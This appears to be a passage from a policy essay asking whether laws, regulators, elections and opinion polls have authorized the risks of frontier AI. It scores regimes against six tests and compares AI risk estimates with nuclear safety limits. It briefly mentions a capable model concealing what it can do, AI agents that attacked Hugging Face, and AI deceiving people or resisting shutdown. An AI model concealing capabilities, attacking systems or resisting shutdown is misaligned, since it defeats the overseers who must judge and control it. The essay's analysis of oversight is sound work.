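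Some people would respond by requiring a two-thirds majority. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus preferred supermajority rules on more general grounds, but Ganghof (2012) argues that his preference rests on disputable readings of liberal principles and can only be defended by giving up equality as the starting point. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 voters in a hundred can block a change that the other 66 want, so each of their votes counts for nearly twice as much. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a change. Companies can already build frontier AI, so requiring two-thirds for new laws would protect the companies. If two-thirds had to permit each dangerous step instead, the public would be protected from the risk, but people who are dying would wait longer for treatments that AI might help develop.

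Requiring new approval at each step seems a better response, because it preserves outvoted people's chance to reverse the decision for as long as possible without giving their votes extra weight. It works only if the steps are small enough that there is some warning before a disaster, and there may be none if a capable model conceals what it can do.

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would insist on equal political rights. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons reply that, by Rawls' own reasoning, these people would care a great deal about reducing existential risk, and they doubt that democracy always minimizes it. If they are right, equal votes might have to give way to safety. But nobody has shown that some other arrangement would be safer, and a ruler who could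 suspend elections by announcing a threat to humanity would have a motive to claim that one exists.

### Six tests of authorization

Consent and democracy protect people in different ways, and both are sources of conditions that a collective decision about a grave risk should meet. Six of these conditions seem most important.

The people deciding need *a real power to refuse*. The same is true of consent, since a patient hasn't really been asked for consent if refusing would not stop the operation. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) applies this idea to public involvement in AI, using Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of participation, which runs from manipulating citizens through consulting them to sharing or handing over power. It says that people affected by a system would have real control only if they could refuse its development, an option that organizers often leave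 out. The Austrian voters had the power to refuse even though the reactor was already complete.

The decision should also be *about this risk in particular*. Consent covers only what the person agreed to. Democratic theory requires less specificity, because voters elect representatives to handle thousands of matters that never came up in the campaign. But the demand for a specific decision becomes stronger as the stakes rise. Häggström notes that even successful AI would upset the whole labour market, and he thinks it unjust to go ahead with that without clear democratic consent. Even if a vote accepted that upheaval, it would not have accepted a risk of death.

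*Adequate information* also comes from consent, because ignorance and deception make consent void. Estlund gives a democratic reason to require it, which is that voters who know nothing about a danger are unlikely to do better than chance at avoiding it. Voters in elections often have little information, and people reasonably accept the results. The case for requiring it is stronger with frontier AI because the companies that want permission hold much of the evidence about their own models. A vote they won by concealing a frightening test result would not meet this requirement.

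*An equal voice* comes only from democracy, since a patient has the whole say over her own operation. When one decision has to cover everybody, Christiano's reason for equal votes applies, and he adds that equal votes suit groups whose members have roughly equal stakes. The stakes are about as equal as they ever get for the risk of extinction, but much less equal for lost jobs, where a clerk has more to lose than a shareholder. Deciding who belongs to the group is harder when the danger crosses borders.

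Both traditions require *respect for individual rights*. Consent lets each person refuse a risk for herself. Democratic theory removes that power and instead limits what the majority may do, so each person's protection depends on how good those limits are. A vote to expose one ethnic group to a dangerous experiment would violate individual rights regardless of turnout. Whether a vote to impose a shared risk of extinction would also violate them depends on how large the risk is and whether people have a right against such risks that a majority cannot waive.

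The last test is *the power to revise the decision*. Patients can withdraw their consent, and voters can change their decision at the next election. Frontier AI could pass this test as long as each approval covered only systems that their developers could withdraw.

Most ordinary laws would do badly on several of these tests. Few voters could explain the safety standard for toasters, and parliament may never have debated it. The standard is still legitimate, because the authorization a decision needs depends on what it puts at stake, and people can still complain after a toaster fails. Someone who believes LeCun can accept all six tests and think that frontier AI needs little more authorization than toasters do.

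### Should anyone vote on technology?

The Townhall article that answers Cooper objects that the market is itself a form of democracy, because companies learn from it what people want. On this view, AI is already developing democratically, even if people's purchases contradict what they tell pollsters. The article cites the remark often attributed to Henry Ford that customers would have asked him for faster horses. It also notes that the American founders distrusted direct democracy and set up a representative government.

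Treating markets as democratic mixes up two meanings of the word. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four things that AI companies mean by the term: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and wider influence over governance. These can conflict. If the public wanted to restrict access to a dangerous system, democratic governance would reduce access. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* similarly objects that democracy is more than access, because its core is a free and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. Customers don't have equal votes in a market. Someone who pays $200 a month for a chatbot has ten times the influence of someone who pays $20, and a person who buys nothing has none.

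Voters can be afraid of new things, but they do not fear them indiscriminately. In 1998 two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms. In 2005 about 56 per cent approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Someone who thinks the crops were safe will consider the second vote a mistake, but the moratorium was temporary and allowed research to continue. Townhall's remark about the founders also supports less than it seems to, because filtering decisions through representatives is a way of having the public decide, and a legislature that votes on AI is the sort of body the founders had in mind.

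The best argument against voting on technology is about liberty. In a free society people may do what the law doesn't forbid, and they need nobody's permission to write a novel, start a religion or invent a machine. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley similarly criticizes a "homogenizing" idea of democracy, in which the majority discovers the true values and then pushes everyone else into going along. His criticism would apply to a public vote on what chatbots may say about religion, and Christiano would agree that such a vote had exceeded its authority.

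But the rule that people are free to act unless forbidden only settles who has to make the case for a law, not whether a good case exists. The rule is most convincing for activities that mainly affect the people who choose them, and democracies already reverse it for some others. Anyone who wants to open a nuclear power station or sell a new heart drug must get approval first. If a company's own scientists think that its work could kill everyone, that work is more like opening a power station than writing a novel.

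Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, makes a more careful case in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022). He opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation has weak grounds, duplicates existing governance, takes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own, causes moral oversights, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand. The first objection matters most here. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain it, Himmelreich thinks that resource-intensive participation is justified where there is coercion, pervasive impact or involvement in a cooperative system, and that AI adds none of these. For instance, a court's software is coercive only because courts are.

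Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that this argument covers one system at a time. They say medicine, finance and the law now depend on AI so heavily that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of it, and they regard this as a broader kind of coercion. That is a loose use of the word, as they partly acknowledge, since nobody threatens people who avoid chatbots. They make a better point about impact, which is that the effects of a technology are hard to assign entirely to the society around it when the technology is part of how that society works.

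Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that listening to the people affected is how developers relate to them as equals and avoid dominating them, whether or not it improves results. They cite an experiment in which people judged an algorithm for dividing goods to be fairer when they could discuss and change its results, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. The finding concerns perceived fairness, and the groups may have judged the algorithm fairer because they saw for themselves that it had done well. But it fits the complaint that a developer who got everything right would still have decided for everyone. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) discuss eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but allow that democratization may have real drawbacks.

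Himmelreich is less opposed to public authority than his title suggests. He wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that make collective decisions, and he says the question is more how to democratize AI than whether to. Someone who agrees with him could still want a legislature to set a limit on catastrophic risk and an accountable agency to enforce it. His objection about the burden of participation is strong when the public is asked to help design every loan-scoring program, but weak when they are asked once, and properly, about a chance of extinction.

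Others want the public much more involved. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that individuals and communities should have a right to help set the goals of AI systems and the thresholds for acceptable risk. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that companies would also gain, since democratic processes produce legitimacy and public support, may cost less than reacting to regulation or lost trust, and could help restrain a race between developers. A company that values the process for these reasons has an incentive to keep it only while it produces convenient answers. Maas and Moreno Inglés call the result participation-washing. The easiest way to detect it is to see what the company does when the public says no.

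## Have existing laws and regulators authorized the risk?

Unlike the verdict of a citizens' panel, a statute legally binds companies. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed statutes on frontier AI, and a developer that obeyed all of them could fairly claim to be acting legally. To claim that the public had also permitted the risk, the developer would have to show that someone with the authority to accept the risk had examined and accepted it.

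### Silence, disclosure, audits and licences

A state can respond to a dangerous activity in roughly four ways. It can stay silent, make the people responsible disclose what they are doing, or order them to manage the danger and let auditors check that they have. The strictest response is to forbid the activity until an official has examined and licensed it.

American drug regulation shows the difference between a regulator approving a risk and merely not objecting to it. Under a 1938 law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug sent evidence of its safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and if the agency did not object within 60 days, sales could begin. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept it off the American market only by repeatedly declaring the evidence incomplete, until doctors abroad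 found that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the agency's approval before any new drug could go on sale. If Kelsey had let the 60 days pass without objecting, the company could have sold thalidomide legally, but it would be odd to say that anyone had decided Americans should take it.

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no authority has forbidden it, and strongly permitted if an authority has considered it and decided to allow it. Legal silence gives only weak permission. So does a disclosure law, because requiring a factory to publish its emissions doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to emit them. Audits are harder to classify because someone must decide how much danger the audit standard allows. If a legislature or regulator decides, the law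 comes close to strongly permitting the remaining danger. If the company decides, the auditor can confirm only that the company has followed its own rules.

A licence gives its holder strong permission, but it may not settle what the holder owes the neighbours. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a couple's complaint about noise from a speedway stadium near their home in Suffolk. The stadium had planning permission, but the court held that this is normally no defence against a nuisance claim, because planning officials have no power to take away the neighbours' legal rights. Parliament does have that power and has used it for railways and an oil refinery. By analogy, an official's licence could let OpenAI release a model without breaking the law, but only a legislature could take away bystanders' right to object to the danger.

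Congress's failure to regulate AI may not mean that it has accepted the risk. A legislature that holds hearings on a danger for years and then leaves it alone has arguably made a choice, but bills also fail because of crowded calendars and quarrels between committees. In the clearest vote on the matter, in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keeping the ban would have been an easy way for senators to vote for leaving AI companies alone.

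### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act goes furthest of the laws in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties and to make them restrict or recall a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release one.

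The Act does not state how much systemic risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they write themselves. Officials can challenge the criteria, but unless they object, Europeans bear whatever risk a developer finds tolerable. Americans in 1960 would likewise have had thalidomide if Kelsey had not objected, though drug makers had to wait 60 days and AI developers do not.

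California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to decide when a model is dangerous, but the statute doesn't limit how high those thresholds can be. A developer could therefore comply with the law while publishing and following a reckless threshold, though the prospect of public embarrassment might deter it.

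New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The legislature passed a much stricter version in June 2025 that forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. California's legislature had passed a comparable prohibition in 2024 in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Voters elect governors too, and Hochul and Newsom could reasonably think "unreasonable" too vague for a technology whose risks nobody can measure. But two legislatures voted for a legal limit on the risk and neither state has one, so it is hard to say that the public has given permission.

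Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before two members of Congress released a federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). None of the three states requires developers to get approval before they train or release a model.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The leading bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in committee in September. The bill would require developers to publish frameworks and safety reports and to pay for yearly audits. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending above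 $10 billion over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The government would license these verifiers, but not the models.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is broader than most because it covers models used inside the company, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were. But according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a final order would lapse after 90 days without a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. The burden of proof would fall on the government, whereas a drug company has to show that its own product is safe enough to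 sell. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would let stricter state laws stand and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Two other bills are more drastic. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing before the most powerful models reach the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), which comes closest to a licence. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until the government sets up a safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities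 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any of these bills that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

President Trump's administration prefers agreements with the companies. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. The administration then kept the rules for these reviews secret, which annoyed smaller companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the White House to publish the rules, arguing that democracy requires public oversight of the government. Officials may have good reason to hide the details of a test for biological weapons, since these could help someone build one, but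 it's much harder to see why they should hide how much danger they are willing to accept.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) notes that the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

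The Accord's outside audits are a real commitment if the companies honour it. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). But the companies and the president settled the terms between them, nobody who bears the risk was a party to the Accord, and the auditors report to the company's own board.

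The administration has also tried to stop states from acting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill requiring developers to publish safety plans cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the privacy group's reply that a president has no power to cancel those laws. The industry has a fair point that fifty sets of rules would be costly, especially for small firms, and even the Utah bill's author thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But if Washington overrode state laws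 without passing one of its own, the public would be worse off than if Washington did nothing, because states would lose their freedom to refuse the risks.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Regulators in other fields decide how much danger the public may face. The FDA approves a drug if the evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will use it. The FRONTIER Act has a similar test. Under its definition, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of both.

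The test suits medicine better than AI, because a patient who disagrees with the FDA can refuse the drug. It also allows large benefits to outweigh almost any danger. In Bostrom's simple model, the prospect of much longer lives would outweigh even a 90 per cent chance of extinction. A verifier would probably refuse to count such speculative benefits. The test is reasonable enough for an incident that kills 60 people, but its definition distinguishes those deaths from human extinction only by the size of the harm to be weighed against the benefits.

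Britain's safety regulator published numerical limits on risk in 1988, after a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. If an industrial activity imposes more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year on a member of the public, the regulator treats the risk as intolerable, normally whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it treats the risk as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Unlike the American bill, the upper limit protects each person from having to bear a high risk because the total benefits to others are greater.

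An estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI can be compared with British risk limits by converting it to a yearly rate. Hinton once suggested a 10 per cent chance within thirty years. If the chance *r* is the same every year, then (1 − *r*)³⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 0.0035, or 0.35 per cent a year. That is 35 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and 3,500 times the level the regulator regards as broadly acceptable. It is also higher than a typical British forty-year-old's chance of dying from any cause in a given year. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent within ten years implies a yearly risk of about 1.05 per cent, or 105 times the limit.

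Defenders of the companies can object that the regulator designed its limits for things like reactors, whose failures engineers can analyse part by part, and that the limits shouldn't be applied to an AI researcher's hunch. That is true, but the hunch would have to be 35 times too high for AI to pass. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to 0.3 per cent over thirty years, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction in that period at 1 per cent is already over the limit. LeCun is under it, because he thinks AI is less dangerous than asteroids, and an asteroid big enough to cause a mass extinction arrives perhaps once in a hundred million years, far below even the level of 1 in a million.

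The British limits were also meant for dangers that threaten people one at a time or in small numbers. The regulator is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It regards a single accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, but it has no figure for one that kills all eight billion people.

American nuclear regulators are even stricter about risks to individuals. In 1986, after publishing drafts for public comment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. That comes to about 5 in 10 million a year, and 0.35 per cent is 7,000 times as high. The commission uses this goal to shape its rules but does not apply it directly as a condition for each licence.

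In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a similar approach for AI. Companies at the time defined their limits by what a model could do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and it was unclear whether these "capability thresholds" kept the risk acceptably low. Koessler and her colleagues recommended that companies first decide how likely and how severe a harm they would accept, use that to determine which capabilities were too dangerous, and then rely mainly on the capabilities when making decisions. They did not want the risk figures to be a strict rule, because estimates of AI risk are very unreliable and companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. They added that regulators should also look into risk thresholds, as "the most legitimate actors" to define them.

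At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say at what point severe risks would become intolerable. The laws that followed have mostly turned that promise into a duty. The European code, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all have companies write down the thresholds they use, but none has a regulator choose those thresholds. Legislators have therefore adopted only the part of the 2024 proposal that concerned companies.

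Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and many safety organizations are making a decision that belongs to the public in a democracy, which is how much risk to accept. They accuse these groups of using talk of an arms race and "speculative" existential risk as an excuse. Their argument draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring a risk, and that a society that lets experts decide how much of it to accept is moving toward autocracy.

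Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, where an unreliable system may kill people long before a superintelligence does. They are harsh toward safety researchers who partly agree with them. Koessler and her co-authors, for instance, encourage companies to experiment with their own thresholds, but they too think regulators ultimately have the better claim to set them. Khlaaf and Myers West also make the past sound more democratic than it was. Appointed officials chose the British and American nuclear risk thresholds after an inquiry or a comment period, and no electorate voted on the figure of 1 in 10,000. But the officials answered to elected governments, published their reasons, and did not stand to get rich from the reactors.

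### Does approval relieve the developer of responsibility?

Common-law courts usually don't accept compliance with the law as a complete defence, so a developer could still be liable if a frontier model that a regulator had approved went on to kill people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives the general rule that someone who has complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be driving too fast.

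Whether a regulator's approval blocks an injured person's lawsuit depends on what the legislature wrote. Diana Levine lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic gave her an anti-nausea drug by a risky kind of injection. The manufacturer argued that the FDA's approval of the drug's warning label barred her claim. In 2009 the US Supreme Court upheld her jury award because Congress had not meant FDA approval to block ordinary lawsuits over drugs. A year earlier, the Court had ruled against a patient whose FDA-approved heart catheter burst during surgery, because Congress had passed a law on medical devices that barred state requirements different from the federal ones.

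AI legislation has so far mostly followed the approach in Levine. The FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that apply to everyone, presumably including negligence law, so a developer with a clean audit could still lose in court. By contrast, California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against injury claims. A private body chosen by the developer could then have weakened the claims of people who had never heard of it, though supporters could argue that companies need some reward for submitting to inspection.

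Legal liability aside, a regulator who approves a risk takes on part of the responsibility for it, but only for what it had a chance to understand. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. It suggests starting with broad principles under close supervision while the state builds up its expertise. If these assumptions still hold, approval today would relieve a developer of very little responsibility, because the developer would know far more about the danger than the regulator.

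The same weakness limits auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, because the framework's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. Opponents of licensing can use this to argue against any licensing, since an agency that can't measure the danger would either refuse every model or approve every model. That is a good argument against licensing as a formality, but a state that can't tell whether a model is safe enough also has no basis for telling the public that it is.

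The legal defence hardly matters for extinction, because no court would be left to hear it, but developers still have to decide beforehand whether an official's approval morally entitles them to go ahead. A developer that believed Hubinger's estimate, told the regulator everything and won approval would have a much stronger moral defence than one that won the same approval by withholding a bad test result.

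### Lobbying and election spending

AI money became a political force in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want more regulation.

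Campaign spending differs from bribery because it is legal and pays mainly for persuasion, and voters may well want to hear what companies think. But it gives people an unequal voice. A fund with $100 million has no vote, but it can influence thousands of votes and decide which candidates are worth backing, while a voter in Ohio who fears superintelligence has only one vote.

Lobbying can also distort what legislators know. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies that lobby for regulation may cite safety to win rules that keep out competitors.

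The bigger spenders did not obviously win in 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress, and the Utah legislator whose bill the White House had opposed beat a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That brings the country closer to the elections Häggström asked for, with AI at the centre of the campaign, but the poll question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres, which people may dislike for their noise and their effect on electricity bills. Those votes don't show what people think about the risk of extinction.

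So far, political spending has not led Congress to authorize the risk. It may have delayed regulation, which helps AI companies because they can do anything the law does not forbid. Nobody can prove that it did, since Congress was slow to regulate technology companies long before the spending began. If a future Congress voted to accept the risk, people on the losing side would have good reason to ask who had funded the winners' campaigns.

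### Scoring the regimes

The table applies the six tests of authorization to the main regimes, with nuclear and medical licensing for comparison. The scores are rough.

| Regime | Real power to refuse | This risk in particular | Adequate information | Equal voice | Individual rights | Power to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
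| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Nuclear licensing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Medicines approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The Accord fails even on revision because only the companies and the president can change it. The state laws score "partly" on the particular risk because they address catastrophe but let the company decide how much of that risk to accept. Under the European rules and the FRONTIER Act, officials could stop a model, but only by intervening, and they could not recall a model that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would also create an official who could raise, but not lower, the size at which a developer comes under the rules, so only Congress could extend them to smaller models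 that turned out to be dangerous.

None of the laws rates better than "partly" on equal voice, not even those on medicines. Elected legislators write the laws and appointed officials apply them, which is how most public decisions work and is probably good enough for a drug that each patient may refuse. The AI laws differ most clearly from the others on individual rights. Medicine protects each person by requiring her consent, and nuclear regulation protects people who live near a reactor by limiting the risk that anyone may impose on them. People exposed to frontier AI have neither protection, and under current laws the companies themselves are the first to decide how much danger those people must bear.

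## Do opinion polls or citizens' assemblies give permission?

If companies are the first to decide how much danger the public must bear, an obvious remedy is to ask the public. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a poll on the subject in October 2025. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre complained at the time that no developer had asked humanity whether its work was acceptable. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

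The institute had asked 2,000 Americans. A well-chosen sample of that size can measure a country's opinion to within two or three percentage points. But the result also depends on the question, and even a perfectly measured opinion may not count as permission or prohibition.

### What people have told pollsters

According to its report *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran the poll online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. It also said that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Afterwards, 30 per cent said that nobody should ever develop such systems, and about 34 per cent said that developers should go ahead only after confirming that they could control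 the systems and make them safe. The firm described these two groups, 64 per cent in total, as "not bought in". It classed 16 per cent as ambiguous and 16 per cent as bought in.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the poll's best-known figure, that only 5 per cent support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. That figure covers only people who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". About 11 per cent more wanted development to go through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, a figure that includes everyone who was undecided.

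Opposition was strongest among people who did well on a quiz about what AI can already do. Of the top scorers, 72 per cent were not bought in, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. The quiz covered AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so people who already worried about such things probably scored better. The result therefore does not establish that informed people are more cautious. Respondents who worked in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52 per cent.

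The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely American voters online in February 2026. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely, while 9 per cent disagreed. Asked to choose between two visions of AI, 80 per cent preferred the one with strong oversight. That vision also promised to protect children, relationships and privacy, while the other left safety mainly to engineers and markets, so respondents may have preferred it for reasons other than oversight.

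Organizations that don't campaign on AI have found similar unease.

- In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.
- Pew asked American adults in February 2026 about the speed of AI's progress. According to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly".
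- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.
- NBC News interviewed 1,000 registered voters at about the same time. According to The Washington Times (2026), 57 per cent thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite.

Pollsters asked about AI again in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's warning. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 55 per cent called slowing AI development a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. The remaining third were unsure or didn't answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future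 AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March, so the news seems to have changed that opinion very little.

The widest comparison between countries came from Public First, a London firm that polled people for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September. It questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six rich democracies: Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Canada and the United States. According to a Ukrainian news report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), support for pausing work on more powerful AI ranged from 45 per cent to a bare majority of 51 per cent, while between 31 and 40 per cent wanted the work to continue.

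None of these results shows how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept. Public First came closest by asking how great the risk of AI destroying humanity was, but the answers it offered were words such as "moderate" and "significant", which could mean one in three to one person and one in a thousand to another. Among the Americans polled, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk but only 48 per cent favoured a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. So at least 15 per cent saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may have thought the benefits worth the risk, and others may not have known what to do. To find out what risk people would accept, a pollster would have to give them a numerical probability, a benefit and the option of waiting.

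### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, reported the most useful test of wording in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17 but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 per cent to 21. The institute concluded that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting the absence of rules.

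Other polls show the same pattern. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Later that month the firm behind the 2025 poll asked 1,000 registered voters whether companies should build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58 per cent were opposed, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The American part of the Politico poll sampled 2,064 adults, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which also lists the three answers people could choose.

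| Source and date | What respondents had to choose between | Share for stopping, pausing or banning |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including slowing down | 30% |
| The Blaze on Politico's poll, September 2026 | Pause, continue or don't know | 48% |
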